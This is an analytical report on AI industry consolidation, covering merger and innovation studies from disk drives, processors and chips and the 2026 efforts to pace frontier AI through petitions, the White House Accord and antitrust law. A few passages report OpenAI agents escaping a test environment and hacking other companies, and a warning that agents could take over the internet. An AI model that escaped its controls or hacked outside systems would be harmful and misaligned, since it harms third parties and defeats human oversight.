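Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows how a cost with no size threshold would affect large and small developers. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books, but not keep a library of pirated copies. That September, the company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. It raised $13 billion from investors the same month.

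Such a bill depends on the number of books copied, and downloading books costs almost nothing, so a small developer could have built as large a pirated library as Anthropic's and owe just as much. At its early 2025 rate, Z.ai's total spending would have taken about two years and five months to reach $1.5 billion. American law sets minimum damages at $750 per work in most cases, so half a million books would cost at least $375 million, or about seven months of Z.ai's spending.

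Authors might accept less from a company that couldn't pay, since they would recover little from a bankrupt developer. But a lawsuit alone can force a company to close. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used AI for legal research, announced in December 2020 that it would close because a copyright suit by the publisher Thomson Reuters had left it unable to raise money. Ross never trained frontier models, and it closed before the period covered here. It is still a clearer case of a legal cost forcing out an AI company than any among frontier developers since 2023.

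### Europe's data protection law

Economists have much better data on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies use personal data, applies to small companies as well as large ones, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The researchers used a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app and how users choose between apps to estimate that, in the long run, the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

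Much of the harm came from the loss of new apps. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will become popular, so halving the number of launches also removes many that would have succeeded. The same could be true of AI laboratories. Few investors in 2023 would have picked DeepSeek to succeed, and if higher costs had stopped it from starting, it would not have appeared in a record of developers that left the market.

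The study compares the store before and after the law, so other changes at the time could account for part of the result. The numbers are also hard to apply to frontier AI. One person can make an app in a few weeks, and a few thousand euros of legal advice may be more than the app will ever earn. A frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year wouldn't leave over a bill of that size.

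*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers. Google and Facebook gained market share, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%.

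In this case, the small suppliers lost business because their customers became cautious. A website could be liable for what its suppliers did with personal data, so a well-known supplier may have seemed safer. A hospital or bank that had to answer for an AI model's mistakes might likewise prefer a well-known developer, and exempting small developers from duties of their own wouldn't prevent that.

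The effect had mostly faded by the end of 2018, when the number of suppliers per website and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels. It lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. A frontier developer that lost its customers for seven months might not survive long enough to win them back, because it would have to keep paying for computing.

Both studies support the claim that a rule with few exemptions for small companies can drive them out of the market or make them lose customers. They are weaker evidence that the American safety laws will do the same, because lawmakers wrote those laws to spare small developers.

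### Evidence that would settle the question

There are too few frontier developers for a simple count of exits to show much. Suppose there are ten, and each normally has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that none leaves is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If higher costs doubled each developer's chance of leaving, the chance that none leaves would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. A year without exits would therefore favour the view that costs have no effect over the view that they double exit rates by only about three to one, which is weak evidence for a claim this important.

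A few years of data could probably distinguish the two rates in a larger group, such as the 47 language model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026. In that group, one rate would produce about five exits a year and the other about nine. But many of those developers are far from the frontier and may leave for different reasons.

The memory shortage allows a better comparison, between developers whose contracts fixed the price of their computing until 2028 and developers that had to renew in 2026. Most signed before anyone knew how expensive memory would become, so the renewal date was mostly luck. If the developers that had to renew were much more likely to close, merge or give up training, higher costs would probably be the cause. The contracts are private, but more will become public as developers list their shares.

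From 2027, the safety laws will allow a similar comparison between developers with revenue just above and just below $500 million. If the duties are a serious burden, some developers will probably keep their revenue just under the threshold or delay selling a product. If none do, the duties probably cost little compared with what a growing developer earns.

Internal documents would be more useful than public statements for explaining individual exits. A board paper written before any buyer appeared could show whether the company was running out of money, and how far computing costs would have had to fall for it to keep going. Competition authorities can demand such papers, and Britain's authority investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024. To find developers that never started, researchers would need records of start-ups that asked investors for money to train a model and were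 refused.

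## Whether progress slowed in other industries that consolidated

No leading AI developer has left the field yet, so nobody can compare the pace of frontier AI before and after losing one. Other industries have longer records. Hard disk drives, PC processors and leading-edge chips are all expensive to develop, and two or three companies have dominated each for years. Progress eventually slowed in all three, apparently more because the physical problems got harder than because the companies had few rivals.

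### Hard disk drives

About a dozen companies made the world's hard disk drives in 1996. By 2016 only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba were left, and rivals had bought most of the others. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies how these mergers affected innovation and how many of them regulators should have allowed.

Comparing years with many firms to years with few wouldn't answer this, because demand and technology were changing too. Igami and Uetake instead built a model of the industry and fitted it to the data in three steps, which they set out in slides from 2019. They began with demand, and found that a 1% rise in price reduced the amount of storage sold by about 1.04%. They then used the Cournot model to work out each company's marginal cost from its market share:

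marginal cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.04)

Marginal cost must therefore have been about 62% of the price for a company with 40% of the market, and about 81% for one with 20%.

The last step estimates what it cost to innovate or merge. In each period of the model, at most one company, picked at random, can choose to leave the industry, carry on as before, invest in innovation or offer to buy a rival. Igami and Uetake looked for the costs that best explain what the real companies did. If companies often merged for a small gain in profit, for example, merging must have been cheap.

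With those costs fixed, they could change the merger rules and simulate the industry again. They started with a ban on mergers once three or fewer firms remain, which is close to what American regulators did. Between 1996 and 2011, regulators blocked none of the high-tech mergers that would have reduced five competitors to four, a third of those that would have reduced four to three, and all of those that would have left two or one.

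| Merger rule | Average number of firms | Total innovations | Average technology frontier (model's scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit every merger | 5.80 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| Block mergers when two firms remain | 6.12 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| Block them at three or fewer | 6.24 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| Block them at six or fewer | 6.46 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

Permitting every merger would have reduced the industry's innovations by about 7% compared with the actual rule, but it would hardly have changed the technology frontier. The number of innovations per firm is about 7.8 under every rule, so the loss comes mostly from having fewer firms. Many of the firms' innovations only helped them catch up with the leader.

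These averages cover many years in which the industry had plenty of firms. The effect is larger when very few are left. In Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft, a firm's chance of investing in innovation rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three, then levels off. A monopolist has less to gain from innovating, as Arrow argued, while two or three firms each try to get ahead of the others. Beyond three, the effect of another rival depends on how much a firm expects to earn. Extra rivals encouraged the most productive firms a little, especially in the early years, but discouraged weak firms in the later years because those firms were likely to leave anyway.

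The steep part of that curve comes entirely from the model, because the industry never had fewer than three firms in the period studied. The draft also used data on only six mergers. The best merger rule changed between versions. The draft recommended blocking mergers at five or fewer firms, while *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such models, reports that the published paper found three to be close to the best threshold. Both thresholds also take prices into account, so neither is simply the number of firms that produces the fastest progress.

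A more serious limitation for the question of pace is that the model can't show whether mergers slowed the growth of areal density, the amount of data that fits on a square inch of disk. The draft treats this growth as an industry-wide trend that firms can't affect, and it defines innovation as an improvement in one firm's productivity relative to that trend.

Areal density grew more slowly as the number of makers fell. The growth rates below are calculated from figures in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017), a presentation by IBM researchers.

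| Period | Main disk makers | Growth in areal density, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | Seven, then six | 48% |
| 2008–2011 | Six, then five | 25% |
| 2011–2016 | Five, then three | 8% |

The slowdown began before the biggest mergers, which suggests they didn't cause it. Growth fell from 39% in 2009 to 20% in 2010, and Seagate and Western Digital announced their purchases of Samsung's and Hitachi's disk businesses in the spring of 2011. Floods in Thailand disrupted production late that year. DSHR's Blog (2020), by a specialist in data storage, also points to physical limits on how small the magnetic spots that store data can be.

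By 2017 only one company made magnetic tape drives and two made the tape, yet tape density had grown by about 21% a year over eight years and 25% a year over the last three. Disk progress, by contrast, slowed with three drive makers. Tape had plenty of room to improve because a bit on tape took up more than 200 times the area of a bit on disk, and tape makers could use techniques that disk makers had already developed. Tape is therefore better evidence about technologies that follow others than about those that lead.

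The history of hard disks before 1996 also suggests that technology affected the pace of progress more than the number of firms did. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in* describes about 20 years in which density grew by around 25% a year, followed by growth of 60% a year after a new kind of read head arrived. The industry was much less concentrated during the slow period than during the fast one.

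The slowdown affected customers less than the density figures suggest. In Fontana and colleagues' data, the price of a gigabyte fell by about 21% a year from 2012 to 2016, partly because manufacturers fitted more disks into each drive.

*Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) examined the hard-drive mergers of 2011 and 2012. Afterward, research spending as a share of revenue rose at all three remaining companies, compared with both earlier years and makers of flash storage. Seagate also launched more new products and obtained more patents, while the results for Western Digital were mixed. However, Western Digital's research share had started rising before the mergers, and China's competition authority had made both Seagate and Western Digital promise to maintain a minimum level of research.

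Research spending can also rise as a share of revenue without rising in total. The industry's revenue fell by 29% between 2012 and 2016, so a company whose revenue fell at that rate would have seen the share rise by about 40% just by keeping its research budget constant. The study is good evidence that research didn't collapse when five firms became three, but weaker evidence that the mergers encouraged research.

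### Microprocessors

Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers between 1993 and 2004. A few smaller companies tried to compete, but none succeeded. Processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters during those years, and Intel and AMD each led at times. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimated what would have happened if AMD had never existed.

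They measured processor quality with speed tests and combined the results with data on prices, sales, costs and research spending. They used this data to estimate how much buyers cared about speed and price, and how efficiently each company turned research into faster processors. They then simulated 10,000 versions of the industry, each lasting 300 quarters.

| Simulated market | Quality steps per quarter | Research spending per quarter | Average price |
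|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $830 million | $194 |
| Intel and an equally strong rival | 0.501 | $652 million | $147 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 | $1,672 million | $297 |

Processors would have improved 4.2% faster if Intel had been a monopoly. After ten years, Intel alone would have been about five months ahead of where Intel and AMD actually were. Intel would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies did together to achieve this small gain. Prices would have been about 50% higher, leaving customers about $12 billion a year worse off.

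The result is surprising, but even without rivals, Intel would have had to compete with the processors it had already sold, which hardly wear out. By 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements. Suppose a first-time buyer values an old processor at $300 and a new model at $360. That buyer would pay up to $360 for the new model, but someone who already owns the old one would pay at most $60 to upgrade. If Intel stopped improving its processors, existing owners would have no reason to buy another.

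Durability alone doesn't explain why a monopoly would be faster, because AMD faced the same need to sell upgrades. The other reason is that a monopolist can charge customers for most of the value of an upgrade, while competition between two companies leaves customers with more of that value. This is also why Intel would have innovated least against an equally strong rival.

Goettler and Gordon find that the result would have reversed under several conditions. Two companies would have innovated faster than one if enough new customers had been entering the market, because upgrades would have mattered less. Two companies would also have innovated faster if buyers had cared more about quality and less about price.

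How easily companies can copy each other also affects innovation. Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, which helped whichever was behind to catch up. In simulations with two equal companies, reducing this help to about 40% of its estimated level made them innovate 11% faster than a monopoly, because a lead became more valuable. Without any help, a company that fell seven steps behind gave up, and the leader slowed down. Innovation was therefore fastest when a lead lasted for a while but a rival could still overcome it.

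The study removes AMD from the start, so it doesn't show what would happen if Intel bought AMD and took over its engineers. Nobody has observed an Intel monopoly, so the 4.2% depends on the model.

Processor performance after 2004 doesn't settle whether Intel needed a strong rival to keep improving its chips quickly. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the performance of a single processor core improved by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from 2003 to 2011 and 7% a year from 2011 to 2018. AMD was weak for much of the last period, but the first slowdown began when AMD was strong. That slowdown also came at about the time when making transistors smaller stopped allowing chips to run faster without using more power, and manufacturers began adding cores instead.

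### Leading-edge chips

Companies that manufacture the most advanced chips face much higher entry costs than those that only design them. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts the price of a leading-edge factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, puts it at $10 billion to $20 billion, and says that one of the newest machines for printing circuit patterns costs over $400 million. *Running Faster* explains Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a factory doubles every four years. That is about 19% a year, far slower than the growth in leading AI developers' spending on compute.

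The number of leading-edge chip manufacturers fell as the cost rose. The newsletter *chip wars* counts more than 25 in the 1990s. About half a dozen reached the 14- or 16-nanometre generation, which arrived in the mid-2010s. GlobalFoundries, one of them, abandoned the 7-nanometre generation in 2018 because of the expense. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the frontier, with China's SMIC some years behind.

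New generations of chip technology at first arrived faster as the industry consolidated. Flamm, an economist who studies the chip industry, finds that a new generation arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. The interval then fell to about two years, even as the cost of factories drove companies out.

The time between chip generations grew again in the 2010s. MacSurfer reported that Intel's 14-nanometre generation took about two and a half years, and that the company expected the same for 10 nanometres, due in late 2017. Intel didn't ship 10-nanometre chips in large volumes until 2019, about five years after the previous generation. TSMC took two years to go from 7 to 5 nanometres, more than two and a half to go from 5 to 3, and about three to go from 3 to 2.

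For decades, each new generation of chip technology cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%. Milind Shah of Google found that this stopped at 28 nanometres, a generation that TSMC began mass-producing around 2012, and that the cost has stayed roughly flat since then (3DTested), even though transistors kept getting smaller.

Costs stopped falling while at least half a dozen companies were still at or near the leading edge, so the later drop to three can't have been the original cause. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, also blamed technical challenges for the longer intervals, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. He had an interest in blaming physics rather than his own company, but the timing supports his explanation.

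Price data can be misleading here because prices can stay high when there are fewer firms, even if technology improves as fast as before. Flamm explains that chipmakers pass on nearly all of a fall in costs to their customers when competition is intense, and that competition between makers of memory chips has weakened. Google buys chips from manufacturers, so Shah's figures might partly reflect what those manufacturers charge. The time between generations, which doesn't have this problem, also grew.

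Physics can't explain why Intel had so much more trouble than TSMC, since both were working with the same materials. In 2018, TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips, which were broadly comparable to Intel's 10-nanometre ones. If Intel had been the only manufacturer left, the whole industry would have had to wait for it to solve its problems. A second or third company can keep progress from slowing even if it doesn't make the leader work any harder.

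Shared suppliers may be another reason consolidation didn't slow the chip industry more. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* describes how companies coordinated innovation across many fields of engineering. When a chipmaker left the industry, it took its own process with it, but the companies that developed the machines and materials kept supplying the remaining chipmakers. AI developers also share suppliers, especially of chips, but they do more of the research that improves their products themselves than chipmakers do.

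### How frontier AI differs

| | Hard disk drives | PC processors | Leading-edge chips | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Shrinking after 2012 | Large, mostly from replacements | Growing because of demand for AI | Potentially far larger |
| Ease of copying | Products nearly identical, but skills hard to transfer | Helped by licences between the two companies | Hard, even with the same machines | Often possible within months |
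| Durability of the product | High | High | High | Low for paid access, high for open-weight models |
| Shared catastrophic risk | None | None | None | Possible |

The larger prize makes frontier AI more like the early years of the hard disk study, when firms still had many profitable years ahead. A fourth or fifth competitor then still gave the most productive firms slightly more reason to innovate. Losing one of five AI developers might therefore slow the others a little, and going from three to two or one would matter more. A large prize can also keep an industry innovating after its original reason to do so has weakened. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that this happened in chipmaking, where demand for AI gave manufacturers a new reason to keep shrinking transistors after smaller transistors stopped being cheaper.

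Easy copying makes the effect of consolidation harder to predict. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations, two equal companies innovated more slowly than a monopoly when catching up was very easy, but faster when it was moderately hard. Leads in AI are short, which suggests that losing a competitor would slow progress less than in an industry where leads last for years. The hard disk model is evidence against this, since its firms sold nearly identical products and still had less reason to innovate when only one or two were left. Neither study measured copying like distillation.

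AI customers usually pay for access by the month or by the amount they use. A monopolist could keep collecting those payments without improving its model, whereas an Intel monopoly would have run out of customers for its old processors. The number of first-time AI customers is also growing quickly, which is one of the conditions under which two companies would innovate faster than one in Goettler and Gordon's model. Their estimate for Intel is therefore weak evidence that an AI monopoly would sustain the pace of progress.

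Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it indefinitely. They could compete with new models just as the old processors in people's PCs compete with new processors. Even a frontier AI monopolist would have to stay well ahead of the best open model to persuade people to pay for its own. That pressure would last only while the open models were good enough for the work customers wanted done.

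These three cases can't test the argument that developers who face a shared danger are more cautious when there are fewer of them, because no disk maker had to worry that a rival's new drive would cause a catastrophe for the whole industry. If that argument is right, consolidation could slow AI more than it slowed disks or chips.

### Measuring the same effect in AI

The closest equivalent to areal density in AI is the highest score any model has reached on a fixed capability index, such as Epoch AI's. If a major developer left, researchers could compare how quickly that score rose before and after. They would also need to know how much computing power the remaining developers used for research, to tell whether any slowdown came from less research effort or from the problem becoming harder.

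Suppose the best score had been rising by 15 points a year while research computing doubled twice a year, so the score rose 7.5 points per doubling. After one developer leaves, the score rises by only 10 points a year.

| Growth in research computing after the exit | Points per doubling | Likely reason for the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.6 | The remaining developers are investing less |
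| Fourfold a year | 5.0 | Progress is harder, or the field has lost useful ideas |

Developers that follow the frontier could help separate the two explanations in the second row, much as tape does for disks. If progress had become harder only at the frontier, these followers, which use established methods, should keep improving at their usual rate for a while. They would probably slow down too if many of the ideas that others copied had come from the developer that left.

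The share of its computing that a leading developer uses for research would be the best sign of whether it feels less competitive pressure. If a close rival left and the leader's research share fell, even though it had enough computing to serve its customers, that would resemble the drop in the incentive to innovate that Igami and Uetake's model predicts when only one or two firms are left. Researchers would need these figures for several developers, because a single company might change its research share for other reasons.

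## Whether leading AI developers have held back together

Some of the theory and experiments suggest that five developers are few enough to agree on a slower pace, and they have had several chances to do so. Since 2023 the leading American developers have made joint promises about how they test and control their models. They have never jointly promised to slow development, although several of their chief executives called for a slower pace in 2026.

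### Promises before 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would pause too. Elon Musk signed the letter and started an AI developer, xAI, the same year.

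That July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared good practice. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Membership does not limit how fast a company develops its models.

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including the Chinese developer Z.ai (then called Zhipu). Four more joined later, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. About twelve of the twenty had published a policy by spring 2025.

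The Seoul commitments therefore include a promise to stop, but each company sets its own limit and judges its own models. The companies did not promise to stop together, so if one did stop, the others could carry on and overtake it.

### The employees' petition

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training.

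Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They said that competitive pressure prevented any developer from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress across the whole frontier, but didn't propose a particular speed. Fortune (2026) describes the petition's wording as careful and slightly vague.

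The petition did not bind any company, even though Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language and Amodei signed it. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), some critics objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. The signatories answered that each company could stop its own work but not its rivals'.

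The government was already holding back some models when the petition appeared. Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions applied to one company's models at a time and delayed releases rather than research. Developers therefore slowed down in the summer of 2026 because of an accident at one company and government orders to two, not because they had agreed to.

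### Amodei's plan and the replies

In September, Amodei proposed a plan for all the leading developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would give researchers time to make them much safer.

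| Step | Who would have to act | Limit on pace | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each developer, with access like an employee's | Each developer | No | Anthropic has begun |
| Developers in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of progress | All leading developers, with government support | Yes | Joint work on standards promised, but no limit |
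| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | The United States, China and others | Possibly | A hotline with China for reporting AI incidents |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take without slowing down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay, and *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it too. The leaders of four of the five American frontier developers, all except Meta, had then spoken in favour of slowing down. But their support required no sacrifice, since it committed none of them to a limit.

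By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. In June, Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. The two positions are compatible if pacing means only slower progress, but they would call for quite different agreements.

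Coordination with China has made the least progress. Amodei welcomed the new hotline, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Nvidia makes chips, and the other five are the American developers with the most computing capacity. Every member of this small group signed the same document, but the group did not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers.

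*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should assess them, and an independent board committee should oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

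The Accord requires safety controls but doesn't limit the pace of development. It has no penalties, and a company could meet all four requirements while training models as fast as its chips allow. An audit could delay a model if it found a fault that took months to fix. But the developer would decide how long to wait, and its rivals could carry on in the meantime, which is why Gan's model predicts no slowdown.

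Developers can agree on controls more easily than on pace because controls hardly affect who is ahead. An audit costs each of these companies little, and all of them benefit if a rival avoids an accident that would turn the public against AI. Slowing down would reduce their revenue, and a company that cheated could take the lead. However, outsiders would have to verify an agreement on pace, and auditors who already knew each company's systems would be well placed to do that.

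The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start". The same day, OpenAI announced a series of products designed to make AI more independent, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump announced a task force in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The government attached dates to the promises in December, when the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have held a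 board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. If Amodei's September warning was right, the danger could arrive as early as March 2027, possibly before the first audit is finished.

### Why an agreement on pace could be illegal

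An American company may slow its own research, but it risks breaking the law if it agrees with a competitor to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning courts will not consider the reasons for them.

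A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain how the antitrust risk depends on the pause's design. In the scheme, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe.

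| Form of the pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Shared auditor | Each developer has its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate |
| Formal agreement | The developers promise one another that they will pause | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |

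Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a pause work by making developers trust it more. They would also make it legally dangerous, because a prosecutor could use all of them to prove that the developers had an agreement.

An agreement among developers to hold back might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought their products. But the companies' lawyers would still have to warn them of years of litigation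 and triple damages.

White House involvement wouldn't necessarily protect the developers from antitrust suits either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. State attorneys general can also sue under federal competition law, whatever the administration prefers. Chen reports that 26 attorneys general have urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

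The closest precedent for holding back research comes from an industry with even fewer major companies than frontier AI. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring for years to delay the development of pollution controls. They settled without a trial or an admission of guilt. If the accusation was true, the case supports the theory that a few companies can restrain their research together. But the technology they allegedly held back protected the public, which gives competition authorities good reason to suspect such agreements.

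### What the law already allows

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some cooperation limited protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge joint research and production ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, and ventures that notify the authorities can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act would probably cover a joint safety laboratory or the development of shared tests for dangerous capabilities.

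The Act would be much less useful for slowing down, because its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, such as a promise to do less research on capabilities. The exception is for restrictions needed to protect the venture's confidential information.

The Act also covers organisations that write technical standards, but only if their procedures are open and balanced, and it doesn't give participating companies the same protection. Private meetings among the Accord's six signers might not qualify. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring as saying that these meetings may raise competition concerns, even though the Accord deals with safety rather than speed.

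An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress create an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation, perhaps modelled on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A close copy would allow developers to warn one another about dangerous capabilities, but not to set a joint limit on research. Congress would have to exempt agreements on pace explicitly to allow that. Without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will judge safety cooperation by the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors.

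A law ordering every frontier developer to stop at a given level of capability would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Another argument is that a limit on research isn't a limit on output. If developers used less of their computing for research, they would have more for serving customers, who could use existing models more cheaply but would wait longer for better ones. Gan thinks this supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But Gan's model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off.

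### Whether consolidation would make regulators more willing

Consolidation would probably make competition authorities less willing to allow a private agreement, because customers would have fewer alternatives if the remaining developers agreed to hold something back. Felstead supports a narrow exemption but expects AI to remain an enforcement priority because the industry is already so concentrated.

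The antitrust treatment of a research collaboration can depend on the number of competitors. In guidelines published in 2000 and withdrawn in December 2024, the American antitrust agencies said they would normally not challenge a research collaboration for reducing innovation if at least three other independent efforts could do similar research. With five developers, two could have worked together under this rule because three others would have remained. If one of those three had closed, the two could no longer have relied on the rule. Chinese developers might have counted as independent efforts, which would have left more room. The rule never covered agreements that were illegal per se.

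Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between separate companies, so two developers that merged could slow down all of their research without anyone's permission. But the authorities would have to approve the merger first, and a merger that left only one American frontier developer would be about as hard to defend as a cartel.

Consolidation might make lawmakers more willing to impose a binding limit, since inspecting two or three companies is easier than inspecting ten. It might also increase public pressure for a limit, because people may not want two or three companies alone to decide how fast AI develops. But those companies would have more influence over the limit.

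### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks the leading developers shouldn't write the rules. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Under them, the government would require other developers to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used, and Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

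Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there. An evaluator paid a fifth as much as the company's engineers would eventually apply for a job there, while one paid as much as the engineers would probably depend on the same investors as the company. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed.

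This objection is convincing against voluntary audits, including those in the Accord, where each company hires its own auditor. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by choosing the auditors and charging the developers a fee.

The suspicion that leading companies want regulation to protect them from competitors is less convincing for a limit on pace, which would burden them more than audits do. A pact that bound only the American leaders would let Chinese developers catch up, so a company seeking protection would do better to ask for expensive licences. The form of the limit also matters, because an equal percentage cut would keep the leader ahead, while a cap on capability would let others catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he meant something closer to a percentage cut.

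Supporters of a common rule reply that it could bind everyone, including the company that proposed it. A legislature could choose a cap on capability even if leading developers preferred a percentage cut, and could apply it to every model sold in the country. Turning the Accord into law as it stands wouldn't achieve this, because its four layers of controls would become compulsory but each developer would still choose its own speed.

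### How to tell whether small numbers helped

So far, smaller groups haven't promised more restraint than larger ones.

| Joint promise | Companies | When a company would have to stop or slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 4, later 6 | Never |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | When it can't keep a model's risk below its own limit |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Never |

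Three cases can't prove much, and the Seoul promise was easy to make in 2024, when models were much less dangerous. The change in the leaders' attitude is also hard to attribute to the number of developers. None of the five American developers left the field between 2023, when the call for a pause changed nothing, and September 2026, when four of their leaders favoured slowing down. Shared alarm is the more likely explanation, since AI had become far more capable in that time and agents had hacked real companies.

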